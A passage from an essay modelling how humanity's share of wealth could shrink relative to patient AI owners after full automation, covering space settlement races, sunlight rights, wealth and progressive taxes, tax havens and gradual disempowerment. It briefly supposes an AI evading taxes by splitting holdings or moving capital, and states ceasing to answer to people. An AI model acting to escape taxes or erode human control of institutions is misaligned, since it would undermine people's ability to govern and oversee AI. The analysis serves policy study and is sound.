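If people spend 1% of their income, the ratio drops from 99 to 73 and they finish with nearly 99% of all wealth. If they spend 10%, it drops to about 5 and they finish with 83%. If they spend half, they finish with about 0.003%. (These figures assume that the AI's own wealth grows 10^13 times. If total wealth does so instead, the AI's wealth has to grow by more, because its share rises, and 83% becomes about 79%.)

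People who spend a fraction c of their wealth each year, whatever the return, spend c ÷ r of their income. For them the formula becomes

final ratio = starting ratio × (10^13)^(−c ÷ r)

The table compares the two habits.

| Return | Years until AI wealth has grown 10^13 times | Human share if people spend 10% of income | Human share if people spend 2% of wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 599 | 83% | 0.06% |
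| 10% | 299 | 83% | 20% |
| 20% | 150 | 83% | 83% |
| 50% | 60 | 83% | 97% |
| 100% | 30 | 83% | 98% |

Growth by a factor of 10^13 takes about 43 doublings. If someone spends 10% of their income, the ratio of their wealth to the AI's falls by about 7% each time the AI's wealth doubles, so their total loss is the same whether the 43 doublings take thirty years or six hundred. If they instead spend 2% of their wealth each year, as a foundation with a fixed payout rate might, the ratio falls by 2% a year, so they lose less in total if growth is faster.

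People would still hold at least half of all wealth when growth reaches physical limits if they spent no more than about 15% of their income until then. Whether they would spend that little depends mostly on their curvature, θ. In the standard growth model, the saving rate cannot rise above 1 ÷ θ, even with very high returns. People with a θ above about 1.18 would therefore always spend more than 15% of their income, and would end up with less than half of all wealth however quickly the economy grew.

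Today's behaviour doesn't show whether people would spend a fixed share of their income or of their wealth if returns rose, because at today's returns the two habits look the same. The richest households in the Norwegian tax records spend about half of their income, counting rising asset prices as income. At a return of 5% or 6%, that is also about 3% of their wealth. If the return rose to 50%, they would end up with almost nothing by continuing to spend half their income, but with 94% of the total by continuing to spend 3% of their wealth.

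The size of the limit matters too. The sunlight that reaches the Earth is about 10,000 times present human energy use, so growth confined to the Earth would end much sooner. But *Space races* (Sandberg 2018), a study of how fast an advanced civilisation could settle the universe, puts the number of stars within reach at about 10^22. If they were all like the Sun, energy use could grow by a factor of about 10^35.

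| Growth ends when people and AI use | AI wealth grows | Share if people spend 1% of income | 10% of income | 50% of income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 10^4 times | 99% | 98% | 50% |
| All of the Sun's output | 10^13 times | 99% | 83% | 0.003% |
| All the stars within reach | 10^35 times | 98% | 3% | about zero |

People whose spending seems harmless while growth is limited to Earth could lose nearly all of their share by the time expansion into space reached its physical limits. Only people who spent about 1% of their income would keep almost all of their share in every case.

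Fast growth preserves most of humanity's share only if growth ends abruptly. Suppose the return is 50% until the AI's wealth reaches a tenth of its final size, and the last tenfold increase then takes 200 years. People who spend 2% of their wealth throughout would finish with about 38% instead of 97%. A gradual slowdown seems at least as likely as a sudden stop, because the best sites and materials would run out first.

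### Could people expand first and enjoy later?

Growth beyond the Sun could not stay fast for long. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume that a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time. After 150 years of expansion at light speed, the volume would be growing by 2% a year, and after 3,000 years by 0.1%. Owners who discount the future by 2% a year would not think most of the universe worth waiting for, and would leave it to others.

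Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled what those others might be like. He assumed that nobody could enforce property rights over empty star systems, so each one would belong to whoever got there first. A colony builds up its local resources and then launches "seeds" towards new stars. Colonies differ in how long they wait before launching and how fast their seeds fly, and after enough generations only descendants of the fastest colonies remain at the front.

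On average, only one of the seeds that a frontier colony launches survives to found another colony. If more than one regularly survived, some colonies could trade the extra survivors for speed and pull ahead. The colonists also have unlimited patience for any investment whose returns keep up with the front. They do not launch until growth at home has started to slow, because until then their capital earns more there.

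In Hanson's model (*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, 2008), selection for patience therefore produces colonists who use up whatever gives them speed and move on, leaving mostly empty regions behind them. They spend very little on luxuries because luxuries would slow them down. Hanson claimed only that there was at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

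A critic argued in 2012 that people who want good lives would have almost no disadvantage in a race to expand through space. A civilisation that wants happy people could copy one that wants only to expand until it had claimed the most distant galaxies it could reach, and only then start using its resources for happiness. Until then, its probes would only have to carry an extra instruction to change their behaviour later, which would take up a tiny part of the data that any probe needs. If the extra weight slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years.

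Even such a tiny handicap would eventually be decisive if there were always more empty space to settle. But the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving out of reach, so settlement must eventually stop. Using more resources to expand faster also makes less sense as the last unclaimed systems fill up, because each extra probe has less left to claim. Computers can check redundant copies of their instructions against one another, so their goals need not drift over generations as animals' genes do.

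Hanson largely agreed that whoever holds a large part of the frontier at the start can hold a large part of what remains at the end, provided they compete as hard as everybody else until the race is over. But he thought this would take a great deal of foresight and self-control. One answer is that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. Another objection is that whoever pays for the probes may get no personal benefit from happy lives billions of years later.

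The critic's argument works only for enjoyment that people postpone. By that argument, wanting happy people eventually doesn't reduce humanity's share, but people who also want holidays this century still lose share by taking them. The disadvantage depends on when people want things rather than what they want, which agrees with the arithmetic of one-off and compounding losses.

Sandberg disagrees with Hanson about how much colonists would waste. Hanson's colonists make short hops over many generations, so selection has time to favour those who burn everything for speed. Sandberg considers probes that cross between galaxies in a few long hops, which leaves few generations for selection to act on. Launching them would also take few resources compared with what they could claim. By his figures, if machines could turn matter completely into energy, the mass of one solar system would be enough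 to send thousands of tonnes of probes towards every star within reach at about 96% of the speed of light.

In Sandberg's simplest race, a small difference in starting resources can decide the whole outcome. Two groups launch at the same time towards the same targets, and each can see what the other is doing. The richer group sends probes of the same mass but uses its extra energy to make them faster, so it reaches every target first. If people started such a race with 83% of all resources, they could win every target, but with 20% they could win none. Gradual erosion of their share before the race would then matter little unless it took them below half.

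Real races would probably be less one-sided. Collisions with dust limit how fast a probe can safely fly, and once both groups reach that speed, extra energy doesn't help. A poorer group can also win by being more patient. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources launches immediately and reaches a star 200 light years away in 240 years. The group with the other 20% would need 361 years if it launched directly, but if it first settles nearby systems and collects their resources, it can arrive after 214 years. Sandberg points out that the richer group made a serious mistake by not doing the same.

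Hurrying to colonise space would matter far less if humanity had no rival. Christiano argued that our decisions can change the date of colonisation only by decades, while the events that put resources out of reach take billions of years. With a rival and no property rights, a few years could decide who gets a galaxy. If owners agreed how to divide space before anyone left, people could keep their share without racing. Hanson thinks such an agreement would become much harder to enforce once colonists were far apart. While growth near the Earth is rapid, a richer and more advanced centre can overtake anyone who breaks away, but it can no longer catch them once growth slows.

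### Does the loss stop when growth stops?

Suppose that growth ends with all of the Sun's output in use, and that nobody expands further. Humanity's and the AI's shares then stop changing if every owner uses the energy that arrives each year and nobody can store it or sell the right to it. With storage or sales, the shares can keep changing even though the AI has nothing new to invest in.

Storage is the simpler case. If both sides hold stocks of fuel that cannot grow, the return is zero, and each stock shrinks by the fraction its owner uses. If people reach the limit with 83% of the total and use 2% of their stock each year while the AI uses none, they will hold half of the remaining fuel after about 80 years. This would happen even if the two sides never traded.

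An AI could buy up humanity's share of sunlight even if energy cannot be stored. An AI with no use for its energy this year could offer it to people in exchange for rights to future sunlight. If a permanent right costs 50 times the energy it brings in each year, the AI can increase its holdings by 2% a year. Starting with 17% of the sunlight, it would own half after about 55 years and all of it after about 89. People would live very well in the meantime, because they would be using the AI's energy as well as their own.

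Sensible people would see this coming and sell less, but they would not stop selling altogether if they were less patient than the AI. As in the models of market selection, the more patient owner keeps gaining share. If time preferences differ by two percentage points, the ratio of people's wealth to the AI's halves about every 35 years when both have a curvature of 1, and about every 70 years when both have a curvature of 2. These figures do not depend on the growth rate, so people would keep losing share even in an economy that does not grow.

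People who limit their spending to a share of their income would lose the most during rapid growth, but once growth had ended they could spend all their income without ever having to sell a right to sunlight. Fast growth would protect people who spend 2% of their wealth a year, but afterwards a patient AI would bid up the price of these rights until the rights yielded less than 2% a year, and people would have to sell some to keep up their spending. To hold on to their share throughout, people would have to limit spending to a small part of their wealth while the economy was growing fast, and to their income once growth had stopped.

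Waiting could also make energy more valuable. Sandberg mentions an argument that using the universe's resources too early, rather than in the far future, could reduce what they achieve by a factor of 10^30. One reason is that computation needs less energy when its surroundings are colder, and the universe is cooling. If the gain took a trillion years to arrive, it would amount to a return of less than one ten-billionth a year. Anyone with an ordinary time preference would use the energy now, while an AI with no time preference would wait and end up with nearly all of the value available in the far future.

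The distance between stars might protect people better than prudence would. Hanson argues that a settled star system could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need to conquer it, so the first settlers could stay indefinitely. Ownership of a region would then depend for a very long time on which of the first colonists had left settlers behind. He thinks selection would only weakly disfavour leaving a few settlers, so people's descendants might keep many of the systems they passed through.

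Owners in separate star systems would also find it hard to buy each other's resources. Shipping energy between stars is expensive, so a distant AI could offer settlers little except information in exchange for their sunlight. Where people and AI shared a system, sales could continue as before. Settlers who had a system to themselves could still run down their own fuel, but their sunlight would probably stay theirs for as long as their star lasted.

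## Could governments stop the erosion, and at what cost?

Christiano suggested that a majority could tax savers in response to a one-time loss, but taxes could also stop a loss that compounds. In the basic law for wealth shares, a wealth tax slows the growth of an owner's wealth exactly as spending does. The wealth of an AI that spends nothing and pays 3% of its wealth in tax each year therefore grows no faster than that of people who spend 3% of theirs. But governments would have to keep collecting the tax for as long as the AI kept saving.

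### How large would the tax have to be?

If people spend the revenue immediately on machine-made goods, the tax has to equal the whole gap in spending rates. If they add it to their savings, a lower tax is enough to put a floor under their share, like the steady payments from AI to human owners described earlier. Their share settles at the level where

human share = tax rate on AI wealth ÷ people's spending rate

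In the table, people start with 99% of wealth and spend 3% of it a year, and the AI spends nothing.

| Yearly tax on AI wealth | Human share in the long run if people save the revenue | Years to parity if they spend it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 153 |
| 0.5% | 17% | 184 |
| 1% | 33% | 230 |
| 2% | 67% | 460 |
| 3% | close to 100% | never |

At a return of 5%, a 3% wealth tax takes 60% of the AI's income. At a return of 30%, it takes only 10%, but this stops the erosion only if people still spend 3% of their wealth. If they spend three-fifths of their income instead, the government has to take three-fifths of the AI's income whatever the return.

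Governments might not need to know which assets an AI owns. If they taxed all wealth at 1% and paid the proceeds only to people, who saved them, people as a group would get back everything they paid plus everything the AI paid. The effect on shares of wealth would be the same as taxing the AI alone at 1%. Such a tax would also reach wealth that people own on paper but an AI controls. However, it would discourage thrifty people from saving, and it would fail if the law counted AI systems among those entitled to a payment.

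### Why would a flat tax fail?

Suppose a government taxed all consumption at 25% and paid the revenue back in equal sums. Trammell and Patel point out that this would not discourage saving, because it raises the price of consumption by the same proportion whether people consume now or later. For the same reason, it would not stop patient owners from gaining a larger share of capital, which would still end up completely concentrated.

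Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, prove that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a one-off levy on existing wealth combined with a tax on wages. A 25% consumption tax corresponds to a 20% levy, which would only delay the erosion of humanity's share because the loss compounds. An AI that eventually spent its fortune would pay the tax then, and people would receive a fifth of its outlay. But an AI that spent its money on electricity for its own purposes might owe nothing, because the tax office would treat the electricity as an ordinary business cost.

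Trammell and Patel conclude that a tax can limit concentration only if richer owners expect to pay a larger fraction of their wealth over time. *Progressive taxation and income inequality in dynamic competitive equilibrium* (Sarte, 1997) showed that a progressive tax lets patient and impatient owners coexist. *Growth Effects of Progressive Taxes* (Li and Sarte, 2003) extended this result to economies in which saving drives growth, as it would under full automation.

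In their model, an owner's tax rate depends on income relative to the average. As patient owners get richer, they keep less of each extra pound, so saving becomes less attractive to them. They stop gaining share when their after-tax return has fallen far enough to cancel their greater patience. If everyone has the same curvature, that happens when

gap in marginal tax rates = gap in time preference ÷ return

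If time preferences differ by one percentage point and the return is 5%, stopping the erosion requires the more patient owner's tax rate on the last pound earned to be 20 points higher. A flat tax charges everyone the same rate, so the most patient owner still ends up with everything.

Li and Sarte fitted a tax schedule to the United States in which someone on the average income pays 17% of it in tax, and 1.68 times that rate on the last pound earned. The table applies this schedule, and a steeper one with a multiple of 2.36, to two equally large groups living on capital that earns 5%.

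| Gap in time preference | Patient group's share of income, American schedule | Steeper schedule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 points | 63% | 55% |
| 1 point | 75% | 59% |
| 2 points | 97% | 68% |
| 2.5 points | 100% | 73% |

Progressivity has to be strong enough to offset the difference in patience, or the impatient group still loses everything. Higher returns make this easier if the owners differ only in patience. At a return of 30%, a two-point difference requires a gap of only 7 points in marginal tax rates. It is harder if people have higher curvature (θ) than the AI. For example, if people have a θ of 2, the AI has a θ of 1 and both have a time preference of 2%, then for both to grow at 10% a year, people must keep 22 points of a 30% return and the AI only 12. That means marginal tax rates of about 27% for people and 60% for the AI.

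Li and Sarte estimated that the American tax cuts of the 1980s, which they treated as a small drop in progressivity, raised long-run growth by 0.13 percentage points a year. Differences in countries' tax codes could explain growth gaps of up to 2.5 percentage points. More progressive taxes also made incomes more equal in their examples, but Sarte had found that such taxes can increase inequality.

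An AI could escape a progressive tax by dividing its holdings among many companies, much as it could get around a cap on income. To prevent this, tax offices would have to find out who controls each company. The flat tax with payments to people would not require that.

### Inheritance taxes and rules about spending

Trammell and Patel favour taxing large inheritances because it would probably discourage saving less than taxing the living. People care less about what their heirs receive than about their own future consumption, and roughly half of what they leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. An inheritance tax could spread wealth more evenly among people, but it would not reach the wealth of an AI that never dies. A government could instead tax AI wealth at fixed intervals. If AIs spent three percentage points less of their wealth each year than people do,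 the tax would have to take about 59% every 30 years to offset the difference.

Trammell and Patel also suggest making rich individuals spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year, as American foundations must. If the government confiscated whatever they failed to spend, the rule would amount to a 100% tax on saving above some limit. An AI that had to spend 3% a year would stop gaining on people who did the same, provided it used the money up rather than investing it. Trammell and Patel expect some owners to spend on things that resemble investment, such as research. An AI could do this easily, since hardly anybody could tell whether it bought more computing power for enjoyment or for profit. The rule would have to list what counts as spending, such as gifts to people.

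A minimum spending rate that applied to everyone could make matters worse. In the earlier example, a thrifty minority with 1% of human wealth kept humanity's share from falling below about half. A law that forced this minority to spend 3% a year would remove that protection, and if the AI found a way around the law, humanity's share would fall towards zero.

Trammell and Patel also consider a *maximum* spending rate, to stop people from running down assets that they and their heirs will need forever. Pension systems similarly stop young people from withdrawing their savings. A limit of 1% of wealth a year would delay parity until year 460, as calculated earlier. Compared with spending 3%, people would consume a third as much at first. Their wealth would grow two points a year faster, so after about 55 years their consumption would catch up with what it would have been at 3%. Many would die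 before then, having given up consumption for a benefit that only later generations enjoyed. The rule would also override people's judgement, and voters could repeal it at any time.

### Harvesting AI's capital

Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to rely first on consumption taxes, while people still do most of the consuming. If AI systems later absorb most resources for their own purposes, governments would have to tax AI capital directly, which Korinek and Lockwood compare to harvesting a growing tree.

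In the model, an AI owns all capital and people live entirely on the tax. A higher tax rate gives people more now but leaves less capital to tax later. If people's utility has a curvature of 1, the best rate equals their time preference, about 4% a year, whatever the AI wants and however productive it is. If the curvature is 2 and the AI's capital would otherwise grow by 20% a year, the best rate is about 11%, because people who will soon be much richer want more of the money now. The tax falls on the whole stock of capital, so in that example a 4% rate takes about a quarter of a year's growth and an 11% rate takes nearly two-thirds.

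This would give people high incomes but no share of wealth. At a 4% tax, the AI's capital and people's income both grow by about 15% a year. People own nothing because Korinek and Lockwood assume that they consume all the revenue. If people invested the revenue and spent 3% of their wealth a year, the same tax would eventually bring them nearly all wealth.

Waiting until AI dominates the economy would also be a mistake if the aim is to protect humanity's share. With world wealth at roughly $500 trillion, a 3% wealth tax on an AI that owns 1% of it would raise about $150 billion in its first year and barely affect anybody else. Existing corporate taxes would not have the same effect, because companies can deduct depreciation and interest, which roughly exempts an ordinary return on investment.

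Most proposals in 2026 aim to reduce inequality between people. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists several from the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would levy a one-off tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would use contributions from technology firms to support workers and infrastructure. OpenAI has revived its chief executive Sam Altman's idea for an American Equity Fund, which would distribute the gains from owning AI. At first, all three would mostly move money between people, because people own the companies. A fund that kept its shares would do more to protect humanity's share of wealth than one that paid for services. Because Sanders's tax would be levied only once, his fund would have to keep its spending low.

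Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka reach a similar view about ownership in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). They expect the machines that AI runs on, such as chips and robots, to be the slowest-growing input after full automation, and so to earn nearly all income. Only policies that spread the ownership of those machines, or the income from them, would then lastingly reduce inequality. Growiec and his co-authors also note that AI-owned capital affects inequality within a country exactly as foreign-owned capital does, since the income goes outside the population.

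### Slower growth and moving capital

Taxing capital slows growth much more when saving drives growth than it does now. In Korinek and Lockwood's example with capital growing by 20% a year, a 4% tax leaves the capital stock 71% smaller after 30 years than it would have been without the tax, because people consume the revenue. An AI that reinvests everything would not respond to the tax by saving less, since it has nothing else it would rather do with the money. A tax on human savers would slow growth more, because some of them would respond by spending more.

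The AI might move its capital instead. Trammell and Patel give three reasons why moving capital would be easier after full automation. First, owners mostly move capital by investing new money elsewhere, which higher returns would speed up. An owner who started with equal amounts in two countries, earned 5% and invested all of it in the low-tax country would need about eight years to have twice as much there as in the other. At a return of 100%, it would take less than one. Second, equipment would wear out or become obsolete faster. Graphics processors lose about 30% of their value a year, so an owner who stopped replacing them would have about a third of that capital left after three years. Third, robot factories would not need to be near skilled workers, so owners could build them in empty regions, on the high seas or in space.

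A land tax is attractive because owners cannot move land abroad, but natural resources earn only about 5% of income today. If people spent 60% of their income, everybody held land in proportion to their wealth, and the state took all the rent and gave it to people who saved it, humanity's share of wealth would settle at about 8%. Trammell and Patel expect natural resources' share of income to approach 100% as factories and solar panels fill the world. A tax on land and energy could then support a much larger human share, if governments could still impose it.

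Tax havens are small today because their populations are small, so other countries can threaten them easily. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. After full automation, a haven could keep growing without more people. If a haven with 1% of the world's capital grew by 20% a year while other countries consumed the proceeds of a 4% tax, it would match them combined after about 113 years, even if nobody moved any capital there. With an 11% tax, it would take about 41 years. By then the haven might be strong enough to ignore threats. Countries that tax and spend would lose ground to the haven just as people lose ground to a patient AI.

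Trammell and Patel call the hope for a lasting global agreement "tenuous". AI might make such an agreement easier by detecting cheating quickly and making threats of punishment credible. The taxing countries could also invest their revenue, which would remove most of the tax haven's advantage.

### Would people still control the tax office?

All these remedies assume that people can still decide what the state does. Trammell and Patel think redistribution would become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer have to let people keep large incomes to reward hard work, and voters tend to resent inherited fortunes more than earned ones.

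But democracy may depend on work. Trammell and Patel discuss the argument that industry led to democracy by giving power to large numbers of workers who could organise. If AI makes those workers unnecessary, they could lose their votes too, or find that voting no longer changes anything. Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to destroy. AI may let many people do enormous damage, for example with engineered viruses, and they think that with some imagination a society could let ordinary people keep enough of this power to give everyone a say. They compare this to going to the gym once work no longer keeps people fit.

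Jan Kulveit and other researchers have warned of "gradual disempowerment", the slow loss of human influence over institutions that no longer need people. A commenter on Trammell's essay, who took part in that work, found the reply unconvincing. People control states because officials, soldiers and police are human, crowds can revolt and elections can remove leaders. The commenter expects people to become less necessary in all these ways at about the same time as wages lose their importance. Engineered viruses mainly endanger people, so they would become less of a threat to a state as it came to run on machines. If the threat did work, the state would have a reason to want fewer people at large.

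The commenter's argument is stronger. A threat of mass violence would end the peaceful conditions in which slow erosion matters, so it cannot explain how people would keep taxing an AI under those conditions.

Timing makes the objection more serious. In the standard case, people still own 96% of all wealth after fifty years. Machines could replace most workers, soldiers and officials well before then, so people might lose the power to tax while their share of wealth still looked reassuring.

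The commenter's argument leaves out what owners could do with that 96%. Landowners dominated many European states for centuries without doing the work themselves, because they controlled what everyone else needed. Human owners of nearly all factories and power stations would have similar leverage over a government that relied on their output and taxes. However, landowners also supplied many of the officers and ministers. A right to property gives little protection against a state that can cancel it, and people without property would have even less.

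Governments could keep people in important posts by requiring human judges, tax inspectors and commanders. But if human officials were slower than machines, a country that insisted on them might fall behind one that did not, much as a high-tax country would.

The form of redistribution matters for the same reason. If a state pays everyone an income from a tax on capital, a later government that no longer answers to people can stop the payments, whereas it would have to seize shares that people held in their own names. Trammell and Patel think spreading power this way is probably the main reason to keep private property after full automation, since a state that owned everything could share out the income just as equally.
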